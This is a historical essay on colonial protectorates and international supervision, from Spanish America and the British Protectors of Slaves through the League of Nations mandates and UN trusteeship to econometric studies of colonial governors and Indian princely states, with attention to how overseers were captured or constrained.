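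Antonio de Mendoza, the viceroy in Mexico, avoided a revolt by not enforcing the parts of the New Laws that settlers opposed. Mexico's encomenderos sent delegates to Charles, and the heads of three orders of friars went along to support them. In 1545 Charles gave way and let encomenderos pass their grants on for another generation. The entry *New Laws of 1542* calls Mendoza the wiser viceroy. He kept the peace among Spaniards, but as a result the Indians had to provide tribute and labour for another generation.

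Spanish officials had a recognised way to do what Mendoza did. An official who received a royal order could kiss it, hold it above his head as a sign of loyalty, and declare "I obey but do not carry out". He then suspended the order and wrote to the king to explain why. Castilian law had allowed this since the fourteenth century, on the theory that a king would never want an injustice, so a harmful order must rest on bad information. This was a sensible way to deal with the king's lack of information when a letter and its reply could take a year. But the official heard mostly from encomenderos and could use the formula to protect them from the king, while Indians had no similar way to suspend an encomendero's demands.

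Charles sent Pedro de la Gasca, a priest, to recover Peru. Gasca won over many rebels with pardons and news of the repeal, and defeated and executed Pizarro in 1548. He then rewarded the loyal settlers with encomiendas, including some he had taken from rebels, so the Indians remained under encomenderos even after the Crown's victory.

The ban on slavery was enforced more effectively. Alonso López de Cerrato, who presided over the high court in Central America from 1548, freed large numbers of Indian slaves despite furious opposition from settlers. His success shows that a determined official could enforce at least part of the New Laws. It may have helped that the settlers had kept their encomiendas, which gave them another source of labour.

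Indians also found ways to influence the Crown themselves. In the 1550s, Peruvian encomenderos offered the heavily indebted Philip II millions of ducats to make their grants permanent. In 1560, Las Casas and another friar made him a counteroffer on behalf of Peru's indigenous lords, 100,000 ducats above the highest Spanish bid. Philip never made the grants permanent, though he also had his own reasons to fear a colonial nobility. Peru's lords had a way to outbid the encomenderos, unlike the cultivators in the earlier example of an officer bribed to hide proof, who had no way to outbid the landholder.

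Mexico later funded protection more regularly, through a form of legal insurance. From 1592, each Indian who paid tribute also paid half a real, a small silver coin, each year towards a special court and lawyers who charged no further fee. Woodrow Borah's *Justice by Insurance* (1983) found that Indians used the court heavily, against each other as well as against Spaniards. But they could not choose or dismiss its judges, and it worked within a system that still forced them to labour. By the early seventeenth century, the population of central Mexico had fallen to perhaps one million, from an estimated 5 to 25 million before the conquest. Epidemics that no protector could have stopped caused most of the deaths, but forced labour and hunger made the losses worse.

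### The Protectors of Slaves

Britain captured Trinidad from Spain in 1797 and kept much of the Spanish law there, which provided for an official to act as guardian of slaves. In 1823 the British government promised to improve the treatment of slaves without yet abolishing slavery. The planter-controlled elected assemblies in Jamaica and other colonies resisted. Trinidad had no elected assembly, so the government could impose its reforms there directly. It published a draft order in March 1824.

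The draft, in Hansard's *HC Deb 16 March 1824 vol 10 cc1064-91*, is carefully designed to prevent capture. The Protector could not own a plantation or field slaves, hold a mortgage on them, or manage an estate for someone else. If he took any payment beyond his salary, he lost the job. To receive his salary each half-year, he had to swear to the truth of a report, which the governor had to forward to London. He also had to conduct prosecutions for illegal punishment, and only the governor could order him to drop one.

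The safeguards were weaker for the Protector's assistants, who were the commandants of the island's districts. The draft allowed for some of them owning or managing plantations, since it set out how they should report punishments they imposed themselves. The Protector could still own household slaves. In Berbice, a former Dutch colony, the Council of Government's *An Ordinance for Promoting the Religious Instruction* allowed a slave owner to serve as deputy Protector if nobody else was suitable. It also set the Protector's salary at 14,250 guilders a year, paid from the colony's revenue, which depended on the plantations.

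The Protector's information came largely from the people he was supposed to restrain. Suppose a Trinidad planter gave a man forty lashes when the legal limit was twenty-five, but wrote "twenty-five" in his punishment book. Every three months he swore to a copy of the entries before the local commandant, who might be his neighbour. The commandant then sent the copy to the Protector in Port of Spain, where the punishment looked legal. The draft order gave the Protector a magistrate's powers but no express right to enter an estate and check.

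To expose the lie, the flogged man would have to complain. He could testify in court only if a clergyman had certified that he understood an oath, and never in a civil suit that directly concerned his owner. The draft made one important exception. If he showed the court recent marks of flogging and gave a consistent and probable account, the planter had to prove that the punishment was lawful or that he had not ordered it. But the man had to reach the Protector before his wounds healed, while living under the control of the planter he was accusing.

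Enslaved people complained even though officials rejected many complaints and had some of the complainants flogged. *A voice for slaves* (Burnard, 2018) describes how women in Berbice had already been taking their grievances to the Fiscal, a public prosecutor whose office the British had inherited from the Dutch. The women had clear ideas about which demands an owner could fairly make. The complaints that Burnard later collected in *Hearing Slaves Speak* are a rare record of slavery in the words, however filtered, of the people who endured it. Planters resented losing control over their estates, as History Workshop notes, and their merchants and allies in Parliament pressed their case in London.

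The Protectors did not make slavery humane, but their reports gave campaigners in Britain official counts of floggings as evidence that reform was failing. Spence (2014) argues in *Ameliorating Empire* that the attempt to reform slavery influenced the timing and form of emancipation. A huge rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 also made slavery look costly to keep. Parliament voted for abolition in 1833, paying the owners £20 million and the enslaved nothing. Most of the enslaved also had to keep working for their former owners, largely without pay, until 1838.

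### The Port Phillip Protectorate

James Stephen, who had drafted the act abolishing slavery, became the senior permanent official at the Colonial Office in 1836. His minister, Lord Glenelg, shared his evangelical religion and sympathy for indigenous people. In Parliament, the anti-slavery leader Thomas Fowell Buxton chaired a Select Committee on Aborigines from 1835 to 1837. The committee reported that British settlement had been a disaster for the people already living there, and that the Crown should protect them because colonial legislatures represented the settlers. The officials and politicians overseeing the colonies from London were probably as well-intentioned in these years as at any time in the empire's history.

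The committee proposed protectors for Australia, and in 1838 Glenelg approved a scheme for Port Phillip, now the state of Victoria. Settlers had been arriving there in large numbers with their sheep since 1835. The Chief Protector, George Augustus Robinson, had earlier persuaded the surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians to surrender, and the government had moved them to an island where most died. His four assistants in Port Phillip were three schoolmasters and a former army officer. They were to learn the local languages, travel with the Aboriginal people, defend them from violence and persuade them to take up farming.

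The protectors learned a lot by counting people, recording names and languages, and investigating killings. But each was responsible for thousands of square miles, and colonists usually had time to hide or burn the bodies. Most Aboriginal witnesses could not testify because they could not take a Christian oath. New South Wales, which governed Port Phillip, passed a law in 1839 to admit their evidence. The protectors needed this reform, but their own humanitarian allies in London disallowed it on the technicality that it was contrary to English law. Parliament changed the rule in 1843, but by then the settlers had more power, and their representatives in Sydney refused to use the new rule.

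In 1842 colonists shot three sleeping women and a child near the camp of Charles Sievwright, an assistant protector. He investigated, and three men eventually stood trial, but a jury acquitted them. The governor suspended Sievwright in 1842 over allegations about his private life that no court tested. In the protectorate's eleven years, Port Phillip's courts convicted no settler of murdering an Aboriginal person, though they hanged several Aboriginal men for killing settlers.

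Glenelg had made the colony pay for the protectorate. From 1843 most members of the colony's legislative council were elected, largely by property owners, and many had grazing interests. The council cut the protectorate's budget. In 1849 a committee recommended closing the protectorate, and it closed at the end of that year. The historian Richard Broome estimates in *Aboriginal Victorians* (2005) that settlers killed about 1,000 Aboriginal people in the district, and that its Aboriginal population fell from around 10,000 in 1835 to about 2,000 by the early 1850s. Disease killed more people than guns did, but the loss of their land and food left survivors with little means to recover.

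Around 1840, Stephen wrote that he knew of no way to prevent the extermination of Aboriginal Australians, and that its causes were "clear and irremediable". He did not recommend stopping the settlers from taking land, which was the obvious remedy.

### New Zealand's treaty and protectorate

In 1840 New Zealand had about 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans. That year more than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the Crown. In the English text they gave up sovereignty and kept possession of their lands. The Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, used a weaker term, closer to "government", for what they gave the Crown, and guaranteed the chiefs their full authority. Both texts gave the Crown the sole right to buy Māori land.

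George Clarke, a former missionary, became Chief Protector, and several of his assistants had grown up speaking Māori. They understood the people they served far better than Robinson's assistants did at first. But Clarke initially also had to buy Māori land for the government, and he protested that this would destroy Māori trust in him. The government meant to fund itself by buying this land cheaply and reselling it to settlers, so it profited from paying low prices to the people it had promised to protect.

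The New Zealand Company, which sold land to emigrants, had powerful supporters in Parliament. In 1843 its settlers at Wairau, in the South Island, tried to arrest two chiefs who had stopped surveyors on disputed land. In the fighting that followed, 22 Europeans and at least four Māori died. Governor Robert FitzRoy decided that the settlers had been in the wrong and took no revenge. His judgment may have been right, but he also had hardly any soldiers. When war broke out in the north in 1845, a British assault on one Māori fort left about forty attackers dead.

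A new governor, George Grey, abolished the protectorate in 1846 and dealt with the chiefs himself. Later that year the new colonial minister, Earl Grey, who was not related to him, instructed him to treat land that Māori did not occupy or cultivate as belonging to the Crown. This would have taken most of the country from them. Te Wherowhero, the leading chief of the Waikato region south of Auckland, petitioned the Queen, and the chief justice and the bishop objected. Governor Grey quietly set the instruction aside, much as Mendoza had done, but this time suspending the order protected indigenous people.

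The protection did not last. Settlers outnumbered Māori by about 1858 and had their own parliament. In 1863 the governor invaded the Waikato, and within a year more than 10,000 British troops were in the country. The colony then confiscated over three million acres, including the land of people who had not fought. In 1867 it created four Māori seats in parliament, far fewer than the Māori share of the population justified. By 1896 the Māori population had fallen to about 42,000.

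### How protection became control

A protector usually told people where to live, how to work and what to believe. His employers saw no contradiction between this and protecting them. In Hansard, the Trinidad order appears next to a royal proclamation warning slaves that they would be "undeserving of our protection" unless they submitted entirely to the laws and obeyed their masters. The Crown made this threat because of an uprising in Demerara the year before, which troops and courts had crushed with more than 200 deaths. The Trinidad order contained both kinds of protection that Menon distinguishes in a paper whose abstract Ernst (2020) reprints: protection as humanity, which shielded slaves from brutal planters, and protection as control, which kept them from resisting.

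Alan Lester and Fae Dussart give the fullest account in *Colonization and the Origins of Humanitarian Governance* (2014). They follow officials such as George Arthur, who moved from Honduras to Tasmania to Canada, and show how ideas about reforming slavery became a programme for governing indigenous people. The humanitarians they describe sincerely wanted to save lives, but also believed that colonisation would go ahead and that indigenous people had to become settled, Christian and industrious to survive it. Gathering people at a farming station could keep them alive, but it also opened the rest of their land to sheep grazing.

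A stronger protectorate with the same aims would have had more power over the people it protected. In 1869 the colony of Victoria gave a board for the protection of Aboriginal people the power to decide where they lived and worked, and who kept their children. Residents of the Coranderrk reserve, led by the Wurundjeri elder William Barak, sent petitions and walked to Melbourne to complain about the board. In Western Australia, a 1905 law made the Chief Protector the legal guardian of Aboriginal children under sixteen, and his department took many of them from their mothers. Matilde Cazzola's research, as described in the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The British Empire's Framework of 'Protection' and Policing* (2024), links protection to policing from the early nineteenth century. Cazzola also studies how officials used protection to justify collecting information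 about the people under it.

Lester and Dussart's account should not obscure the differences between officials. An Aboriginal family in 1841 was probably safer near a protector's camp than on a hostile sheep run, and the people who complained to the Protectors of Slaves evidently thought complaining was worth the risk. But protectors had a strong incentive to treat resistance to their authority as a sign that people needed more protection, and the people in their charge could not end the arrangement.

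### Did intentions or leverage matter more?

The Colonial Office, under the same permanent official, set up protectorates in Port Phillip and New Zealand within two years of each other. Both employed religious men with some sympathy for the people they were protecting. Māori still suffered terribly, but they kept most of their land in the North Island for about twenty years, while Aboriginal people in Port Phillip lost almost everything within fifteen. Good intentions in the Colonial Office can't easily explain this difference.

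One possible explanation is leverage, meaning the protected people's power to harm the interests of those who mistreated them. The online essay *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, by a self-described layperson, lists the usual reasons why Māori had more leverage than Aboriginal people in Port Phillip. Māori had acquired guns through trade, built sophisticated forts, and had chiefs with whom the British could negotiate. Settlers also valued trade with them, and Auckland's early settlers relied on them for food. Aboriginal people in Port Phillip fought too, but in smaller groups with few guns, and the settlers wanted their land far more than their trade.

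The essay also suggests that Māori benefited because Britain colonised New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when humanitarian feeling was stronger. This explanation doesn't fit Port Phillip, which settlers occupied only five years before the Treaty of Waitangi. One of them, John Batman, claimed to have made a treaty with Aboriginal elders there in 1835, but the governor declared it void because he held that the land belonged to the Crown.

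The most useful evidence comes from cases where officials' intentions and indigenous people's leverage favored different outcomes. Glenelg wanted to protect Aboriginal people, but they had little leverage and lost their country. When Earl Grey wanted to take land from Māori, who had considerable leverage, his own governor would not try it. In southern Africa, intentions and leverage both favored the Xhosa in 1835, when Glenelg ordered a governor to return land he had just annexed from them. Glenelg thought the annexation unjust, and holding the land would have required an expensive garrison. Britain annexed much of it again in 1847, after another war.

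Intentions still mattered in New Zealand. In 1844 a Commons committee friendly to the Company condemned the treaty, but the minister, Lord Stanley, refused to break it. A minister with fewer scruples might have started a war sooner, despite the expense. Māori leverage could also provoke an attack. In the 1850s several tribes chose a Māori king, partly to stop land sales, and the governor treated this as a challenge he had to defeat. Their strength gained them time, but it was not enough once thousands of troops arrived. British taxpayers paid for much of the war, which gave land to the settlers.

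A few cases chosen after the fact can't settle whether leverage explains the outcomes. Anyone who knows that Māori did better will look for Māori strengths, but if Māori had done worse, the same person could easily have found weaknesses, such as bitter wars between tribes. The two colonies also differed in disease, terrain, type of farming and the speed of settlement. Treatment in New Zealand worsened as the settlers' numbers grew, as leverage would predict, but the humanitarians were losing influence in London over the same years, so weaker intentions could also explain the decline. A fairer test would be to list every colony that had a protector, score each people's leverage before looking at what happened to them, and check whether the scores predicted how much land they kept and how many survived.

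## The League of Nations mandates: expert supervision without inspection

The protectors in Port Phillip and New Zealand worked for the same empire as the settlers they were meant to restrain. After the First World War, the victors tried supervision from outside. They agreed to hold the German colonies and Ottoman Arab provinces they had conquered as mandates, supervised by the new League of Nations in Geneva, instead of annexing them. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, the founding text, made the well-being of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilization". Burke had called the East India Company's power a trust too, but this time a permanent committee would check how the trustees behaved.

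Seven governments held fourteen mandates. The Arab territories were supposed to become independent fairly soon, most of the African ones much later, and South West Africa and the Pacific islands perhaps never. *Globalization and its Discontents* (2016) describes this as a radical project of creating sovereignty out of colonial territories, but the Covenant set no dates for independence. It promised to consider the wishes of the former Ottoman communities when choosing who would rule them. In July 1919 a Syrian congress resolved that Syria would not accept France under any circumstances. France still got Syria, and took Damascus by force the next year.

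### Ten experts in Geneva

The League's Council appointed the Permanent Mandates Commission, which had nine members at first and ten from 1927. They sat as private experts, and the rules excluded anyone whose job made him directly dependent on his government. Most came from countries that held no mandates. But only two of the members' countries had no colonies, according to the encyclopedia entry *Permanent Mandates Commission*, and several members had governed colonies. The most influential, Frederick Lugard, had been governor-general of Nigeria. A retired governor knows what to ask other governors but is also likely to sympathise with them.

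The Council was at the centre of this arrangement, and Britain and France had permanent seats on it. They also held most of the important mandates, so they helped to appoint their own supervisors and to decide what to do with the supervisors' advice.

Each government wrote a yearly report on its territory, following the Commission's questionnaire. It sent a representative to Geneva, sometimes the territory's own governor, and the Commission's members questioned him. They wrote their observations after he left, and he could add his comments. The League published all of this, including the minutes. The Council usually asked the government to do what the Commission suggested, but neither body could fine a government or dismiss an official.

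Inhabitants had to send their complaints through the government they were complaining about. A charity in London could write straight to Geneva, but a farmer in Togo had to hand his petition to French officials, who could attach their own comments. The Commission's chairman, the Marquis Theodoli, said in June 1927 that some petitions never arrived. That December, a British minister admitted that officials in one British mandate had refused to forward one (Hansard, 1927). The Commission also rejected any petition that was incompatible with the mandate, which ruled out the most common complaint, that the foreigners should leave.

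In 1926 the Commission told the Council that it sometimes could not judge whether a petition was justified without hearing the petitioner. The Council asked the mandatory governments for their views, and all of them objected. They argued that hearings would turn the Commission into a court, weaken their own authority and encourage troublemakers, and the Council agreed with them.

The Commission never inspected a mandate either. Haiti's delegate had proposed yearly missions in 1920 that would question the inhabitants, and in 1925 the Commission's Spanish member, Leopoldo Palacios, suggested a visit to Palestine. Theodoli thought that accepting such visits in principle would be great progress, but nothing came of the idea. Yet the League could take part in an investigation on the spot, at least in a country too weak to refuse. In 1930 an international commission with a League member spent months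 in Liberia, an independent African republic, taking evidence on forced labour. It found that senior officials had profited from the trade, and the president resigned within months.

### The Bondelswarts

The Bondelswarts were a Nama community in the south of South West Africa, which South Africa had taken from Germany in 1915. They lived by herding and hunting with dogs. South Africa put a heavy tax on dogs, which pleased white farmers who wanted the Bondelswarts to need wages. In May 1922 the community refused to hand over several men to the police, including Abraham Morris, a veteran of an earlier war against the Germans. The territory's administrator, Gysbert Hofmeyr, led nearly 400 men against the community, supported by two aircraft that bombed the Bondelswarts' camp. About 100 Bondelswarts died, including women and children, as did two of Hofmeyr's men.

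Haiti's delegate denounced the killings before the League's Assembly that September, and the Assembly asked the Commission to look into them. The Commission took up the case in the summer of 1923, more than a year after the bombing. No Bondelswart appeared before it, and its evidence came mainly from a quite critical South African inquiry and from the official South Africa sent to Geneva, who had been the administration's second-in-command.

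The members blamed the tax and other grievances for the trouble, and they criticised Hofmeyr for commanding the troops himself, because he could hardly judge their conduct afterwards. But they said they could not tell whether he had used too much force. Theodoli added a harsher statement that the administration had put the settlers' interests first. The Council passed a mild resolution, and Hofmeyr kept his post until 1926.

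A visit would have helped here, because the members did not know what had happened at the camp and survivors could have told them. But knowing might not have changed the result. The members knew enough about the dog tax to condemn it, and the Council still did very little.

The killings also led to a legal dispute over sovereignty. South Africa convicted Jacobus Christian, the Bondelswarts' leader, of treason, and he appealed on the grounds that treason is possible only against a sovereign. The court upheld his conviction, although, as an editorial comment titled *status of the inhabitants of mandated territory* reports, it concluded that the government of South West Africa did not have full sovereignty.

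### Damascus

The Commission knew about the bombardment of Damascus. A revolt had begun among the Druze of southern Syria in July 1925, and in October rebels entered the city. French forces shelled and bombed it for two days, killing perhaps 1,500 people. The Commission's autumn session opened on 19 October, during the bombardment. Within days European newspapers were describing the ruins, and Syrians abroad, who could write to Geneva directly, sent many petitions.

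France asked for time to prepare a report, so the Commission postponed the matter to a special session in Rome in February 1926. There it questioned Robert de Caix, who had helped design French rule in Syria. It criticised the frequent changes in French policy and the way French officers had governed the Druze, but did not question France's right to stay. In May, two months after the session ended, French forces bombarded the Maydan quarter of Damascus and killed hundreds more.

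France had recalled its high commissioner, General Sarrail, soon after the first bombardment, and replaced him with a civilian senator who had represented France at the League. That choice suggests that the French government cared about its reputation there. But Sarrail also had many enemies in the French parliament, and the recall came months before the Commission said anything. The concessions that followed, including an elected Syrian assembly in 1928, were probably due more to the cost of the revolt than to the League.

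In this case, inspection would have added little. The Commission was unwilling to tell a great power that it had forfeited its mandate, and the Council, where France sat, would not have acted on such a finding. When the Council discussed the Commission's methods later in 1926, it criticised the Commission for asking too much.

### Samoa

In 1918 New Zealand's officials in Western Samoa let a ship carrying influenza dock at Apia, and about a fifth of the population died. In the 1920s the administrator, George Richardson, tried to modernise village life and banished chiefs who resisted. Samoans and some local merchants formed a protest movement, the Mau, which boycotted the administration and asked for self-government. New Zealand exiled one of the Mau's leaders, Olaf Nelson, a wealthy trader with a Samoan mother and a Swedish father.

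Nelson travelled to Geneva in 1928, and nearly 8,000 Samoan men, most of the territory's male taxpayers, signed a petition. The Commission would not hear him, but it heard Richardson, one of New Zealand's representatives. It found no breach of the mandate, blamed Nelson for stirring up the Samoans, and thought New Zealand should have been firmer. On 28 December 1929 New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession in Apia. As many as eleven Samoans died, among them the high chief Tupua Tamasese Lealofi, who had been calling for peace.

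The historian Susan Pedersen discusses this verdict in a Toynbee Prize Foundation interview, *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015). Samoa, she says, had a working economy, representative institutions and almost universal literacy, and could plainly govern itself. Palacios was the only member who saw that the Mau resembled national movements in the Baltic states or the Balkans. The others thought agitators had led simple people astray, and Pedersen attributes this view to race. Lugard, in particular, believed people of mixed descent like Nelson were degenerate.

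The Commission knew the petition had 8,000 signatures and explained them away. More facts might have changed a few minds, but a member who thought Samoans could not have political opinions of their own could have explained away a crowd in Apia too. Policy changed only after New Zealand's voters elected a Labour government in 1935, which recognised the Mau and let Nelson come home.

### What empires had to say

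Pedersen's *The Guardians* (2015) is the fullest history of the system. She studied the crises that reached Geneva, using the archives of the ruling governments as well as the League's. She told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that mandates were generally not governed differently or better than colonies, but that empires had to defend their conduct to an international audience in terms of the inhabitants' welfare. Officials learned to make this defense. France did it clumsily at first over Syria but became good at it, and could then use the Commission's approval to justify its rule.

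This supports the earlier worry that a respected overseer can help a bad arrangement survive. The governments supplied most of the evidence, so they had a good idea of which claims the Commission could contradict. But when a government justifies itself by a standard, its critics can appeal to the same standard, as Syrians and Palestinians constantly did. They sent more than 80% of the petitions the Commission considered.

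An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion. In the early 1930s, the American political scientist Ralph Bunche went to West Africa to compare Togo, a French mandate, with neighbouring Dahomey, an ordinary French colony. He found little practical difference between them. Michael Callahan, however, argues from his studies of the British and French mandates in Africa that the League's rules made imperial rule there more restrained and less military, for example by limiting the recruitment of African soldiers. South West Africa provides another possible sign of restraint. When the Rehoboth community defied the government in 1925, South African forces surrounded the town and flew aircraft over it, but killed nobody.

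Pedersen herself claims larger effects on international politics. She thinks the system's greatest achievement was to establish that the ruling powers were not sovereign in the mandates, so they could not annex them or deny their people sovereignty forever. Her other main example is Iraq, where, in her account, Britain found the League's interference so tiresome that it preferred to make the country independent in 1932 and keep its influence through a friendly king.

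Aksakal, Del Pero and colleagues (2017) debated these claims with Pedersen in *Imperi e mandati*. Erez Manela objected that Britain had ruled through client kings long before the League existed, and had given Egypt a similar limited independence in 1922. He also doubted that talk in Geneva did more than earlier campaigns against colonial abuses. Pedersen replied that Iraq was different because it joined the League, so the League rather than Britain now judged who counted as independent. She conceded that her research could not show how much the mandates contributed to the end of empire, compared with Indian nationalism or the Second World War.

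Her reply holds for the rules of international politics, but independence did not protect everyone in Iraq. The League had made Iraq promise to respect its minorities. In August 1933, less than a year after the Commission's supervision ended, Iraqi troops massacred Assyrian Christians in the north.

The League left the ruling governments in control of the evidence and the remedy, which explains the system's failure better than the opposed interests of the colonisers and the colonised do. *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, The Nation's review of Pedersen's book, says those opposed interests make the system seem bound to fail in hindsight, but they are also the reason for having an overseer at all.

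The best evidence for a larger effect took decades to emerge. South Africa wanted to annex South West Africa after 1945 and argued that its duties had lapsed with the League. The International Court of Justice disagreed in 1950. Its opinion, as quoted in a later United Nations report, was that supervision was an important part of the system and that South Africa still had to send annual reports. South Africa ignored the opinion, but no major government accepted an annexation, and the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990 after a long guerrilla war. The legal distinction did nothing for Jacobus Christian, but it may have helped later generations gain independence.

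### When the inspectors could visit

The League's supervision collapsed early in the Second World War. In *Mandatory Statehood in the Making*, the conclusion of her book, Pedersen (2015) describes how American pressure led to a second attempt, in which Bunche played a part. Most of the remaining mandates became trust territories under the United Nations. Its Trusteeship Council sent missions to each territory, normally every three years, and heard petitioners in person, neither of which the Commission could do. But the ruling government had to agree to the dates of the missions and controlled much of the itinerary.

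The members changed as well. The Council consisted of governments, half of which ruled trust territories and half of which did not. Each had one vote, and a simple majority decided. The Soviet Union was a member and had reason to embarrass the colonial powers. The Council also worked under the General Assembly, which soon filled with former colonies. If the Council did better than the Commission, the reason could be the visits, the hearings, the members or the period.

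Samoa is a useful test because New Zealand governed it under both systems. In 1946 Samoan leaders petitioned the UN for self-government, and in 1947 a UN mission spent several weeks there. It took the demand seriously and recommended a legislature with a Samoan majority, which New Zealand soon set up. Samoa became independent in 1962. Inspection may not fully explain the contrast with 1928, because New Zealand's government was already sympathetic by 1947 and announced a similar plan shortly before the mission's report came out.

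In 1951 the British evicted about 3,000 Meru people in Tanganyika to make room for white ranchers. The Meru spokesman, Kirilo Japhet, addressed the UN in person in 1952, as Nelson had hoped to do in Geneva. The Trusteeship Council regretted the evictions, but Britain went ahead with the ranches. The hearing had more effect in Tanganyika, where Japhet toured describing it and helped build a nationalist movement. In 1954 a visiting mission proposed independence within 20 to 25 years. Britain rejected that timetable as too fast, but Tanganyika was independent by the end of 1961.

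Uganda, a British protectorate that no trusteeship mission had visited, became independent ten months after neighbouring Tanganyika, a trust territory. Togo and Dahomey, which Bunche had compared, became independent three months apart in 1960. The Gold Coast, an ordinary colony, became independent in 1957, before any African trust territory except British Togoland, which joined it. If inspection had been the main cause of independence, the inspected territories should have been well ahead. Their politics may have been freer before independence, and the UN may have put pressure on neighbouring colonies too, which these dates would not show. But most of the difference in outcomes between the 1920s and the 1950s seems to come from decolonisation.

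Even under the League, membership affected oversight. Germany joined in 1926 and wanted to stop other powers from absorbing the colonies it had lost. The Commission then pressed much harder on sovereignty, although it had gained no new powers of inspection. Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that after Germany announced its withdrawal in 1933, the Commission's work no longer went to the full Assembly and the press lost a regular occasion to report on it.

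Inspection probably made the most difference where the facts were in doubt and someone with power wanted to know them. Neither was true in the Marshall Islands, part of a Pacific trust territory administered by the United States. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test dropped radioactive ash on inhabited islands, and the islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests. Everyone knew what had happened, and UN missions had already visited the territory. The Trusteeship Council, of which the United States was a member, asked for better precautions, and the tests continued until 1958.

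## Statistical studies of colonial officials and forms of rule

The comparison between trust territories and ordinary colonies relies on a few independence dates. Economists have tried to find stronger evidence by collecting records on hundreds of officials or districts and looking for chance events that changed who governed whom, such as a new minister in London or the death of a prince. These studies compare one kind of colonial rule with another, so they can't show what would have happened without colonial rule.

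### Governors with friends in London

Until 1930, the minister in charge of the Colonial Office could appoint governors largely as he pleased. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) studied what happened when a governor had social ties to the minister. The detailed figures here come from an earlier draft of the paper (Xu 2017) and may differ slightly from the published ones. The draft covers 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966, excluding India, which had its own ministry.

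Nobody recorded which governors and ministers were friends, so Xu inferred connections from their backgrounds. He counted a governor as connected to the minister if both were hereditary peers, both had attended Eton, both had attended Oxford or Cambridge, or they were within sixteen steps of each other in a family tree of the British elite. This is a loose measure of friendship, since two men sixteen steps apart may never have met, but a loose measure is more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

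Suppose a governor who went to Eton spends six years in one colony. For the first three years the minister is also an Etonian, and then an election brings in a minister with no connection to him. The governor and the colony stay the same, so if revenue then rises faster than in other colonies over the same years, the loss of his connection to the minister is a plausible reason.

Before 1930, the same governor earned about 13% more when he was connected to the minister, because ministers moved their connections to larger and better-paid colonies. Within a single posting, he collected about 4% less revenue while connected. He also granted more exemptions from import duties and spent about 11% less on new public works. After 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments, the gaps in pay and revenue disappeared.

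Xu argues that governors with a friend in London made less effort because they could win promotion without good results. But Xu also cites research on Chinese officials whose connections made them perform better, apparently because they needed both connections and results to be promoted.

Sir Richard Temple's conduct in two famines suggested that one man could behave very differently when his instructions changed. Xu made many similar comparisons, and his results support the view that an overseer's conduct depends on his conditions as well as his character. Xu also tried to measure the harm from choosing worse governors. He estimated that each additional year under a connected governor lowered revenue growth over the whole appointment by 13 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

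The main weakness is that the reform applied to every colony at once, at the start of the Depression, so there are no unreformed colonies to compare. Xu's method removes shocks that affected all governors equally, but it can't remove a change that affected only connected governors, such as old school ties coming to matter less in British politics. The minister also kept the final say over appointments after 1930. The revenue estimate depends on roughly 110 of the 729 appointments, those during which a governor gained or lost a connection.

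Revenue is also the centre's measure of success. When the officer in the earlier example cut a village's rent from 500 rupees to 400, the cultivators were better off, but the treasury's share fell from 250 to 200. Measured by revenue, his performance fell by a fifth, five times the drop Xu found among connected governors. Xu explicitly takes no position on whether more revenue was good for the colonies.

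Some of his other results suggest that the lower taxes did little to help ordinary people. The import duty exemptions benefited local elites, and British newspapers were more likely to report unrest in a colony when its governor was connected. But the newspapers reported what interested British readers, and none of these measures shows whether people in the colony had more to eat.

### Princes, British officers and missing heirs

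British officials governed about three quarters of India's population directly. The rest lived in princely states, where Indian rulers managed internal affairs while Britain controlled defence and foreign policy. In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, Iyer (2010) compared the two kinds of territory after independence, when both had the same government.

Simply comparing directly ruled districts with princely ones is misleading because the British had taken the better farmland. Directly ruled districts had about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, compared with 1,080 in the princely ones. Iyer therefore needed a cause of direct British rule that was unrelated to a district's prospects.

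She used the Doctrine of Lapse, under which Governor-General Dalhousie refused to recognise adopted heirs between 1848 and 1856 and tried to annex any state whose ruler died without a natural heir. Earlier governors had usually accepted adoptions, so the princes had little warning. Economists call an accident like such a death an instrument. To be valid, it must change who ruled a district without affecting the later outcome in any other way.

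During Dalhousie's term, rulers died without natural heirs in eight states, which cover 20 modern districts. He annexed four of these states, which contain 16 of the 20 districts (80%). For other reasons, he also annexed 18 of the 161 districts where no such death occurred (11%). A ruler's death without a natural heir therefore raised a district's chance of direct rule by almost 70 percentage points.

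In the 1981 and 1991 censuses, the share of villages with good roads was 13.4 percentage points lower in districts where a ruler had died without an heir, after controlling for geography. This figure understates the effect of direct rule itself, because such a death did not always lead to annexation. It raised the chance of direct rule by 67 percentage points, also controlling for geography. Dividing 13.4 by 0.67 gives an estimated reduction of 20 percentage points due to direct rule. On average, 43% of villages had such a road.

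Using the same method, Iyer estimated that direct rule reduced the share of villages with a middle school by 9 percentage points, from an average of 25%, and the share with a small local health centre by 5 points, from an average of 7.5%. Iyer found no clear difference in primary schools or crop yields. Infant mortality in 1991 was about 27 deaths per thousand births higher in directly ruled districts, compared with an average of 80.

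The method fails if a missing heir harmed a district in some other way, perhaps through years of political turmoil. Iyer checked this using rulers who died without heirs after 1858, when Britain no longer annexed their states. These deaths had no clear effect on public facilities overall, although primary schools were scarcer. This is mostly reassuring, but eight states are a small sample. When Iyer compared only districts within the same modern Indian state, the average difference linked to a missing heir shrank from about 5 points to about 1. Much of the gap may therefore reflect differences between regions, or what state governments did after independence.

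### Why might a prince have governed better?

The civil service that Mill admired ran the British districts and chose its officers by examination, while the princes inherited their positions. If Iyer's estimates are right, they count against the view that well-selected experts are enough.

Iyer suggests that the princes had better incentives than British district officers. A typical prince ruled for about twenty years and could expect to see the results of a new school. In 1936, two thirds of the district officers had been in their posts for less than a year, and the usual penalty for bad work was a transfer. Britain could depose a prince for misrule, and it deposed rulers in 21 of the 71 princely states in her data. Those 21 states later had no better facilities than the directly ruled districts.

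Britain may thus have done better by supervising princes, with the power to remove bad ones, than by ruling directly. The evidence is suggestive at best. Every prince faced the threat of removal, so we can't compare them with princes who didn't. The states where Britain deposed a ruler were also badly governed already, and bad government would leave fewer schools whether or not the threat improved government in other states.

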